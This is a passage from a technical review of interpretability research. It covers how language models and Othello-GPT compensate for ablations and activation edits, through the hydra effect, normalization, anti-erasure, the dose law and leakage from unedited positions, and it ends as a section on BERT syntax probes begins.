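The experiments with Chinchilla also cover only one model, one kind of prompt and whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. For edits to a world state, though, the main limit is that McGrath and colleagues measured compensation only in the logit of one token.

A layer can raise a logit directly and also write information that later layers use. For example, attention layer 18 might write that Honus Wagner was a baseball player, which would raise the logit for "baseball" and give later layers a fact to use. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18, most later attention layers kept their direct effects. Those layers may never have used what layer 18 wrote, or layer 20 may have restored the missing information as well as the logit. McGrath and colleagues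 point out that their data fit both explanations, and that telling them apart would take experiments with several ablations at once. They list whether there is a hydra effect for features as an open question.

What a probe shows after an edit depends on what the later layers restore. In the earlier example, a researcher changed an agent's representation of a coin's location from east to west. If later layers restore only the preference for stepping east, a probe at a late layer still reads "west" while the agent walks east. The agent then looks as though it has registered the coin's new location but doesn't care about reaching it. If later layers restore the location itself, as in recomputation, the probe reads "east", showing that the edit did not last.

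Resample ablation comes close to an edit. Each replacement comes from a prompt about something else, so it may introduce a rival fact, such as a different athlete's sport. But the researchers tracked only the original top token and averaged over 15 replacements. Their results therefore don't show whether the rival answer became more likely, or whether the network restores correct information as readily when it has been replaced with false information as when it is missing.

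Patrawala and colleagues provide some evidence from the residual stream. They compared the vectors that pairs of layers write, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Across about 100,000 tokens, neighboring layers in the affected models averaged about −0.2, whereas layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly aligned. They then changed the size of one layer's contribution to the next layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it made the similarity positive, so the next layer wrote partly in the direction of what was missing. This effect was strongest in the earlier layers.

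So compensation can extend beyond the logits to the vectors that later layers read. It may not restore a particular fact, though, because the similarity covers a layer's whole contribution, and a vector can point partly in the right direction without restoring the component that encodes, say, a location. In the intact models, the correction was also selective. The next layer cancelled a change almost completely along some directions and amplified it by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the boost may come from a different mechanism than the correction in intact models.

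## Repair on ordinary text, and whether it is repair at all

Unfinished factual statements and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests, and a model might compensate on them in ways it rarely does on other text. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text from The Pile, the large mixed dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. They used resample ablation with unrelated passages to remove single attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. As before, repair is the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the logit, here the logit of the correct next token.

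Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head the researchers kept the 2 percent of tokens where that effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed repair, though the repair was partial on average.

Repair varied widely around these averages. Pythia-410M sometimes barely repaired the loss of a head and sometimes overshot, giving the correct token a higher logit than before. For one head with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similarly loose relation for whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic, but the relation was no clearer for single heads. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

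They were less worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so an ablation that understates their importance by half will usually still identify them. The errors mainly affect borderline heads.

### The normalization divisor

In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalization and the matrix that produces the logits come after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found repair for these heads, and normalization had to be the cause.

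Let S be the divisor, which is proportional to the size of the residual stream. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The divisor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. The 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's effect because it rescales the whole logit, not just the head's share.

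For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Zero ablation can shrink the residual stream so much that removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit.

It is harder to say how much repair comes from normalization. The often-quoted figure of about 30 percent comes from Rushing and Nanda, who divided the normalization effect on each token by the head's direct effect, capped the result between 0 and 100 percent, and averaged. Elsewhere they call this a share of self-repair, but it is a share of the direct effect. The cap also affects the average. The average could also be 30 percent if normalization made up for the whole loss on 30 percent of tokens and none of it on the others. Rushing and Nanda advise treating the number as a sign that the mechanism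 exists, not as a precise measurement.

Unlike the other mechanisms, normalization can't change which token ranks first, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor. If an edit has put a new answer ahead of the old one, rescaling increases the new answer's lead.

### A few neurons that erase less

The second mechanism is weakened erasure, which McGrath and colleagues had found in whole MLPs. Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons and called it anti-erasure. They removed one head just before the last MLP in Pythia-160M and, on each token where that MLP repaired most, picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct logit in the intact model, and lowered it less once the head was gone. The MLP as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring only the layer's total would have missed the erasing neurons.

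A few neurons can account for much of the repair. When one late head was removed from Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP restored at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases.

Choosing the best of 11,008 neurons separately for every token is bound to turn up some large changes, though. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 percent of the neurons in the layer shift a little, mostly cancelling each other out. The most helpful neurons also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, which is evidence against a dedicated group of repair neurons.

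### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models' repair was purposeful. The normalization result made them doubt this, because the divisor in normalization isn't there to compensate for ablations. They suggest that repair could instead be a by-product of how models normally reach an answer, an idea they call the iterative inference hypothesis.

On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to perform the same function, such as copying a name. The first to do so also changes the stream in a way that stops later heads from repeating it. If a researcher removes that head, the change never happens and a later head performs the function instead, so no component needs to detect damage.

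Some of their evidence comes from heads that respond to their own output. When they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, its direct effect fell, and larger additions lowered it further. This would be expected if the head writes less when its output is already in the residual stream. They also found that GPT-2's backup name movers copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On more general text, the backups sometimes copy names even without ablation.

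Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Heads that attend to the previous token, and the induction heads that continue repeated sequences, did not seem to be repaired, although Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal. Many known circuits also depend on a fixed sequence of different steps, which a later layer can't easily redo. The hypothesis may describe only some of what a network does.

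Patrawala and colleagues suggest a related account of the opposition they found between neighboring layers, in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, with more context, would remove the wrong ones. They did not test this directly, but they did find that the opposition is learned. In the language model OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through training and had appeared by 21 percent. On both accounts, later layers respond to what earlier ones wrote even when nobody has intervened.

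### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues built a general challenge on that idea. They argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. Later components already respond to an earlier component's signal in the intact model, with a fixed strength and sign. An ablation changes the signal, so the response changes too, without any new mechanism switching on.

Testing this requires turning the signal down gradually, because a single deletion compares only two states. Gradual reduction needs a scale, so the experiment used a task with two opposite answers. Four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The outcome was the correct answer's margin, which is the average logit of its spellings minus the average logit of the wrong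 answer's spellings.

In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict. Setting the core to its values on the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57 percent. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement, m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner, and v the value to which the researchers set it. Then

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

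A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so their mean, m, is 2. Replacing the activation on the true statement with zero gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2, so an edit meant to delete the signal reverses and doubles it.

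The usual ablations therefore give different doses on different prompts. The dose from mean ablation averages near 0 on balanced data, but it reached a magnitude of 5.1 on some pairs. Resample ablation leaves the signal roughly intact if the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer, and roughly reverses it otherwise. This variation could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but that is still a conjecture for ordinary text, where most passages have no opposite partner to define the scale.

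#### The nested intervention

The researchers then measured what a later component contributes at each dose. They worked with directions, each a fixed vector that a part of the network adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Most of these were the outputs of single neurons. For each direction they took four steps:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose on the statement and record the margin.
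2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and record the direction's activation there.
3. Return to the dosed statement, replace the direction's activation with the one from the partner, and record the margin again.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first.

The result, E, is positive if the direction supports the correct answer at that dose and negative if it opposes that answer. E is a total effect, because everything downstream of the direction may respond to the replacement. Earlier studies of self-repair mostly measured direct effects on the logits, which makes components far from the output hard to detect.

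The proposed law is a straight line:

E(dose) = own + gain × dose

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and "gain" is how strongly the direction's contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with negative gain a counterweight and one with positive gain a relay.

For neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model, own is −0.393 and the gain is −0.398. The table compares the line with an invented neuron that has the same end points but responds only once the core's signal is gone.

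| Dose | Core's signal | E under the law | E for an invented switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| +½ | Halved | −0.59 | −0.79 |
| 0 | Absent | −0.39 | −0.79 |
| −½ | Half reversed | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The real neuron promotes the word "false", and in the intact model it pushes the output away from the correct verdict. This push weakens as the core's signal does. At the half doses, the neuron's measured contribution was within about 0.02 of the fitted lines, whereas the switch would deviate from the law by 0.20 at a dose of +½.

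### What the 81 directions did

Ahmad and colleagues chose directions from the weights alone, before applying any dose. A direction qualified if the words it most promoted or suppressed included some related to truth or falsehood. Of the 81 qualifying directions downstream of a core, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had gains indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff.

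The paper describes the 68 as following the law, but the cutoff tested only whether the line slopes, not whether it is straight. In a separate test of straightness, the researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked the fixed line against results at the two half doses. The typical error was 9 percent of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model.

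A quadratic through the same three points fits better still, with about a sixth of the line's squared error. Joining the nearest measured points gives about a quarter. The curvature is small, and allowing for it hardly changes the gains, so the response is smooth and roughly straight, which is enough for most of the argument. Beyond full reversal the response levels off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines.

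The gains also relate to the weights. Directions tended to have larger gains when the vectors through which they read the residual stream more closely matched the vector that the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The measure of this match ignores sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. The result supports the view that the connection exists before any ablation, but it isn't specific to the gain, because the match is about equally correlated with how much each direction contributes in the intact model.

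The original pretrained models showed the same kind of response, so instruction tuning did not create it. In GPT-2 small, the researchers applied doses to two name-mover heads and measured ten later heads from the published circuit. Seven followed the law, all with negative gains. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude.

#### Is it the divisor again?

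Normalization could produce some of this effect, since changing the core may change the divisor. Ahmad and colleagues checked one strongly responding direction in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model, but did not check Mistral. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, and at most 0.6 percent at a dose of −1. In half the cases, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed response. At large enough doses, the contributions of all three directions switched from opposing to supporting, which a positive scaling factor cannot cause.

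This doesn't contradict the 30 percent figure from Rushing and Nanda, because deleting a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, while swapping in the opposite value doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not extend to deletion.

### A switch or a standing response

In the dose experiments, the tested directions generally began to respond as soon as the main signal weakened. This is good evidence against repair by a component that stays inactive until the main signal fails, because the response of such a component would be flat at first and then rise.

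In scaling experiments on ordinary text by Patrawala and colleagues, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion to the earlier layer's contribution. This independently supports the explanation that apparent repair is weakened opposition. But weakening can only reduce opposition to zero, and some early layers went further and wrote in the direction of the missing contribution, so weakened opposition doesn't fully explain their response.

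Each plotted point in the dose experiments is a mean over several hundred statements. If a component switched on sharply, but at a different dose for each statement, the mean could still change smoothly with dose. Ruling this out would require curves for individual prompts.

#### Some counterweights are backups

The conclusion that apparent repair is just a component opposing the answer less has a larger problem. A counterweight is defined by its slope, and a component can have a negative slope without opposing the answer. Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of the Mistral model has an own value of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093. According to its fitted line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 when the core's signal is absent and 0.188 when it is reversed. It does almost nothing until the core weakens and then supports the correct answer, which is how a backup component behaves. Another Mistral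 direction, in attention head 22.20, supports the answer throughout, contributing about 0.22 in the intact model and 0.39 when the core's signal is fully reversed.

The slope can't distinguish erasure from a backup that fills any shortfall, because both respond at the same rate, as the toy functions from the Chinchilla experiments showed. Even the perfectly dormant backup that Gong and colleagues constructed would look like a counterweight if its primary heads could be turned down gradually, because its contribution would grow in step with their loss. Iterative inference predicts the same pattern, since a layer that corrects the remaining error should write less when earlier layers have left less to correct.

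Ahmad and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the dependence is there before the ablation. They have weaker evidence that all the compensation is released opposition, because that claim depends on the intercept as well as the gain, and the intercept groups some of their counterweights with the backups.

Research that separates repair from other effects that offset the damage finds both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing less, other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalization accounted for most of the remainder.

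The balance changes with model size. After a loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M repaired slightly more than the whole loss, while Pythia-12B repaired about a quarter of it. The smaller model's suppressing heads normally subtracted an amount equal to about 25 percent of the final margin, compared with 5 percent in the larger model, so the smaller model had more suppression to release. Holding selected backup heads at their normal outputs raised the damage in Pythia-12B from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so backups still helped the larger model. These results cover only the task with two names.

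#### How far the dose law reaches

Apart from the test in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of judgment at one token. They say it is an open question whether the results hold for other tasks, especially ones where the model writes at length. They looked only at directions with recognizable truth-related words, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about the network as a whole, and the search would have missed a backup that writes something less legible. The law applies only while the core stays within the range of values it takes on the two statements. They also acknowledge that their data don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the core's signal in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

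### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

None of these studies edited a model's representation of the state of the world, so applying their findings to such edits is an inference. The accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when an edit changes the agent's representation of a coin's location from east to west while its camera still shows the coin in the east.

Let s be the represented location, with +1 for east, 0 for deleted and −1 for west. In an invented network, the representation adds 2s to the difference between the logits for stepping east and west (east minus west). A later component then responds in one of three ways. A standing opponent adds −0.8s. A backup triggered by absence adds 0.8 only if s is 0. A backup that fills the shortfall compares s with the camera image and adds 0.8 × (1 − s). The table gives the total, where a positive number means the agent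 steps east.

| Later component | Intact (east) | Deleted | Changed to west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing opponent | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Backup triggered by absence | 2.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| Backup that fills the shortfall | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

With a standing opponent, the agent turns west. The opponent now pushes against west as it used to push against east, so it weakens the edit without restoring the old location. As in the toy case of pure erasure, it could hide the edit completely only if the representation already had no net influence. If all self-repair worked this way, a null effect would be fairly good evidence that the representation doesn't drive behavior.

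A backup that activates only when a signal is absent hides part of the effect of deleting that signal. It does nothing when the signal is changed to west, because a signal is still present. An edit would therefore reveal a dependence on the signal that ablation understates.

The backup that fills the shortfall causes the most trouble for inferring goals. In the table it only weakens the edit, but if its strength were 1.5 instead of 0.8, the total after the change would be +1.0 and the agent would keep walking east. Because the backup recomputes from unedited input, a null effect would then be weak evidence about whether the agent wants the coin. The backup's slope can match a standing opponent's exactly, so applying the edit in small steps would not distinguish the two. Changing the camera image while holding s fixed would distinguish them, since only the backup reads the image.

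Real networks probably combine these responses. An edit can have a large effect without changing what the model does. When Ahmad and colleagues gave the core neurons their fully reversed values, the margin fell by more than half in all four models but on average still favored the correct answer.

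## Othello-GPT: a disc flipped inside the model and flipped back

In the coin example, a later component restored the old location by reading a camera image that the edit had not changed. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello, seems to undo edits in much the same way. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model and made the first edits to it in *Emergent World Representations*. They changed a fact that the model represented instead of removing a component, and the rules of Othello determine exactly how the predictions should change.

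### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. One disc can change color many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

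Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model was given no board, colors or rules, and learned only to predict the next square. It has eight layers, and each of its activation vectors contains 512 numbers. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy. Memorized games can't explain this accuracy, because top predictions were still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

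Li and colleagues tested whether the model computes the board state by training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activations at the latest move. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. Small nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7 percent at the seventh layer, compared with about 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023) that the linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its code for "black" reverses from one move to the next. Linear probes trained to make the same distinction work almost perfectly. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) measured an accuracy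 of 90.8 percent after the first layer, 98.3 percent after the fourth and 99.5 percent after each of the last three.

### Editing the board

Suppose the disc on E6 is white and a researcher wants the model to represent it as black. Li and colleagues edited activations only at the last move in the list, because the model predicts the next move from there. They worked as follows:

1. Run the model normally up to a chosen starting layer.
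2. Take the activation vector x at the last move and adjust it in small steps until the probe reports a board with a black disc on E6.
3. Run the next layer, which reads the edited vector along with the unedited vectors at all earlier moves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, then record the predicted moves.

Each adjustment in step 2 is

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, ∂L/∂x is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent on the activations, with the weights fixed.

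The researchers tested 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors for reachable boards and 2.59 for unreachable ones. Editing from layer 4 onward worked best, reducing the averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal move among the N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 percent of cases had no errors.

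The unreachable boards are the harder test because the model can't have seen them in any game. Its predictions still followed the edit, which is strong evidence that later layers calculate legal moves from the represented board. Othello-GPT is therefore useful for checking null effects, because we know the board representation drives the predictions. If some other edit to the board changes nothing, the first explanation to consider is a problem with the edit.

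### The disc that came back

Li and colleagues edited every layer from the starting layer to the last because they expected an edit at only one layer to fail. In one case shown in an appendix, they started at layer 5 and turned the disc on C4 black. When they probed the activations after layer 6, before editing them again, the disc was back to its original color. They repeated the edit there and at every later layer, and the disc stayed black.

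The disc changed back, so layer 6 must have written something that outweighed the edit. In GPT-2 small, backup heads restored a preference for one answer, but in Othello-GPT the model's representation of the disc's original state seems to have returned.

However, the layer-6 probe could also show the old color without the network having restored anything. Each layer has its own probe, and gradient descent can settle on any change that alters the output of the probe it is applied to. It might find a change that flips the layer-5 probe's output but has little effect on the rest of the network. Nanda distrusted the method for a similar reason, because such a powerful search can push a model far from its normal functioning.

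This objection applies less to edits that simply add a linear probe's direction for a square. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes at different layers have similar directions, so a change that registers at one layer should also register at the next.

### Why editing one position leaves the true board in place

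Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who had all worked on the original study, explained in a 2025 paper on world models why an edit at one layer is easy to undo. After 20 moves, the model's activations form a grid with 20 columns, one for each move, and eight rows, one for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell holds one activation vector. Information travels up each column and, through attention, to the row above in columns further right. The model predicts move 21 from the top cell of column 20.

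An edit at layer 5 changes only the cell in row 5 of column 20. The other 19 cells in row 5 still hold what the model computed from the real game. When layer 6 computes the next cell of column 20, its attention heads can read all 19, so information about the true board bypasses the edit. To prevent this, an edit would have to cover a complete cut, a set of cells that every path from the input to the output must cross. At layer 5, that set is the whole row.

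The successful edits were made in the last column, at rows 4 to 8. True information could still arrive from the other columns, but the edits overwrote the result each time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that someone may yet find a way to edit a whole row that works at a single layer. One difficulty is that each column represents a different moment. Column 10 represents the board after ten moves, and if the edited board can't be reached by legal play, no earlier board is consistent with it.

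They also cite the 2022 finding that editing only one layer had a positive but weaker effect, and attribute the weakness to leakage. That explanation looks doubtful. In the 2022 experiments, only the starting layer varied and every edit continued to the last layer, so a one-layer edit changed only the top cell of the last column. That cell is a complete cut by itself, because only the conversion into logits follows it and nothing can leak in. The effect was probably weak because the model had already turned the board into moves. The disc on C4 is better evidence of leakage.

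#### What the other positions supply

The unedited columns could supply either the moves themselves, from which later layers recompute the board, or board states the model has already computed for earlier points in the game. There is some evidence for each.

Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares into every column. Immediately after these heads, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Other heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move, or only to the opponent's, which helps the model work out whose disc is where. An eight-layer transformer can't update the board one move at a time through a 60-move game. As Nanda points out, it has to compute the boards for all positions in parallel, so the information needed to compute a board is spread across the whole grid.

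Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, provide evidence that board features also pass between columns. They retrained an Othello model and measured which parts of the training signal built these features. Many squares don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the signal from predicting the next move had no detectable influence, but the signal from later predictions, which reaches a column through attention, had a modest positive one. So the model learns to represent such squares partly because later columns use them. Weight sharing had a larger influence. All positions use the same weights, so a feature that the model learns because it is useful at one position also appears at others.

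The attention heads may also explain why C4 eventually stayed black. Hazineh and colleagues classify about 87 percent of the heads in layers 5 and 6 as tracking one player's moves, but only about a quarter of those in layers 7 and 8. The later heads also tend to attend only to recent moves. They therefore supply less information about the true game, so an edit in the upper layers might last even without being repeated. Li and colleagues do report that editing only the deepest layers changes the represented board.

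None of this rules out a second source within the edited vector. The model separately represents which discs the latest move has flipped, and Nanda and colleagues could change its predictions through that feature alone. Subtracting it for one disc reduced the average error on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. An edit to a disc's color may leave this record of the flip in place. (The experiments on the language model BERT, in the next section, deal with copies inside a single layer.)

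### Edits that come too late

Edits to the deepest layers change the board the model represents but do not change its predictions to match. Hazineh and colleagues investigated this by editing one layer at a time. They picked two possible next moves at a given point in a game. They ran the model on the game with the second move, then changed the activations at one layer to represent the board that the first move would have produced. If the model uses the board after that layer, its logits should become similar to those for the first move.

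Across 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predictions, even though probes read the board there with 99.5 percent accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there to predict moves.

A neuron that Nanda found in the sixth layer shows how this could happen. It seems to fire when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds one of the player's own. This pattern makes a move to the empty square legal. Once the neuron has fired, flipping the middle disc does not remove its contribution from the residual stream. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Singh and colleagues found neurons for this trapping rule concentrated in layers 5 and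 6, just before the point where the edits stop working.

*MetaOthello* reports a similar limit for a broader edit, which rotates the whole activation vector from the coordinates for standard Othello into those for a variant called Iago. At layers 1 to 7, the rotation made the model predict Iago moves about as well as it normally does, however long the game. At layer 8, the rotation worked well for the first prediction but worse as the game went on, because it could only relabel an answer the model had already computed for standard Othello. The rotation may work at layer 7, where the board edits failed, because it also converts any moves the model has already worked out.

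An edit that is undone and one that comes too late can both leave behavior unchanged. So can an edit to a representation that the model never uses. Further tests can tell them apart:

| | Edit undone | Edit too late | Representation never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at later layers | Returns to the old state | Stays at the new state | Stays at the new state |
| Repeating the edit at later layers | Changes behavior | No effect | No effect |
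| Making the edit at earlier layers too | Can change behavior | Changes behavior | No effect |

Researchers therefore can't conclude that the model ignores a representation just because a probe confirms that the edit lasted. A late edit passes the same check, so they also have to try editing earlier.

Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer model, which has no earlier layer to edit. Its activations also contained a readable board, but editing that board did not change the moves, so the researchers concluded that shallow networks don't use it. But if they made the edit after the only layer, as they did in their larger models, no later layer could have computed new moves from the edited board. The edit would then almost certainly have had no effect, whether or not the layer had used the board in its own computation.

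### Replacing the whole board

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) found both kinds of failure in one experiment. Baldwin trained a similar model on 5 million games and inverted its linear probe to convert any chosen board into an activation vector. The experiment replaced the model's entire activation vector at one layer, at the last move of a different game, with this vector and made no further edits. Baldwin measured error as the probability that the model then gave to moves that were illegal on the new board.

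In about 28,000 tests, errors were lowest when Baldwin replaced the vector after layers 4 and 5. If the replacement came too early, the represented board mostly reverted to the true one. Replacing the vector too late failed because the new vector lacked partial results that the model needs to find legal moves. This differs slightly from the late failures above, because overwriting the whole vector also deletes any moves the model has already worked out, leaving it with neither the old answer nor the new one.

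Baldwin's probes read the board most accurately at layer 6, but edits worked best slightly earlier, so a researcher who chose the layer by probe accuracy alone would have edited too late.

In another experiment, Baldwin edited the representation of whose turn it was, without directly changing any disc. Over the next few layers, the model rebuilt the board with the colors roughly reversed. The colors still reversed, with some errors, when the edit came after layer 3. So the middle layers are still computing colors from the moves and the turn, and can overwrite an early edit to a disc.

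#### Editing a preference

Baldwin also trained a model on games in which each player favored one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80 percent of the time. Probes on the model's activations identified the preferred corner with up to 99 percent accuracy. Much of that accuracy comes from disc positions, since the same kind of probe reached 93 percent on a model that had not been trained on biased games.

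Editing the preference at a single layer disturbed the represented board at first, but the board recovered its true state over the following layers and the predictions returned to normal. Repeated edits at several layers sometimes made a new move the most likely one, but never fully removed the old preference. Baldwin could not switch a preference from one corner to the opposite corner.

The model predicts what a biased player will do and need not have any preference of its own. The result still matters for tests of goals because past moves reveal the player's preference as well as the board, so the model could infer the old preference again from the unedited positions. The edit may also have been poorly targeted, because its direction overlapped so much with those for the discs. Baldwin's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

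### One layer or all of them

Edits at one layer sometimes work, at least in part. In his first experiments, Nanda reversed the model's coordinate for a disc only once, after the fifth layer or, in one case, the fourth. In each of the few cases he tried, the model's predictions shifted partway toward the edited board. Newly legal moves tended to remain less likely than moves that had been legal all along.

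For their systematic tests later that year, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction at every layer. When they flipped a disc, the model's predictions had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. When they erased a disc, making its square empty, the figures were 0.02 and 2.73. When they varied which layers they edited, the predictions changed only if they edited enough of them. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or that the model may be repairing itself, as in the hydra effect. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

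A third possibility is that editing more layers only makes the edit stronger, since the same vector is added to the residual stream eight times instead of once. Baldwin adjusted the strength of a single edit after layer 4 and used it to flip two discs, and the predicted moves matched the new board almost perfectly.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found the same sensitivity to edit strength in a 12-layer model trained on chess games. Weak edits had little or no effect, and much stronger ones made the model output nonsense. At a suitable strength, edits with linear probes succeeded 88 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore check that a stronger edit also fails before they attribute a null effect to repair or to an unused representation.

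A stronger edit can also change more than the researcher intends. In one of Baldwin's tests, flipping the disc on A1 also flipped the one on B2, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The model then gave a low probability to a move that was legal on the board Baldwin meant to create, though its prediction matched the board it now represented. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, argue that separate probes for each square miss part of how the model organizes the board, because squares and colors are distinct concepts. If the directions for different squares share components, editing one square is likely to affect others, so a researcher should check the whole board after an edit.

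### When the moves come before the board

The model may also rely less on the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. They suggest that it may use simpler rules at this stage, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. Hazineh and colleagues likewise suspected that the model relies on surface statistics late in the game, because their one-layer edits had less effect then.

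But the model still uses the board at that stage. When Nanda and colleagues edited every layer in positions after move 30, the average error was 0.11, versus 1.99 without an edit. The simpler rules could produce a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board, much as the iterative inference hypothesis proposes.

Leakage could also explain why one-layer edits do less late in the game. The model can recover the true board from nine unedited columns at move 10 and from 49 at move 50. To distinguish this from a real shift toward simpler rules, researchers could edit the same late positions at one layer and then at several, and probe whether the old board returns after the single edit.

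## Two copies of a sentence's structure in BERT

An edit to Othello-GPT can fail because later layers recompute the true board from unedited positions. An edit can also miss a second copy of the information in the vector it changes. The clearest example comes from BERT. Two studies, a year apart, tested whether question-answering BERT models use a sentence's grammatical structure, and reached opposite conclusions.

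Linguists draw a sentence's structure as a tree that shows which words belong together, and some sentences fit two trees. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either child may have the telescope. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used ambiguous sentences like this one to test two versions of BERT. They trained probes to predict the tree from the activations at each layer. Depth probes predicted how far each word is below the root, and distance probes predicted how many branches separate each pair of words. They then used gradient descent to change the activations at one layer until the probe's output matched the other tree, much as Li and colleagues later did with Othello boards.

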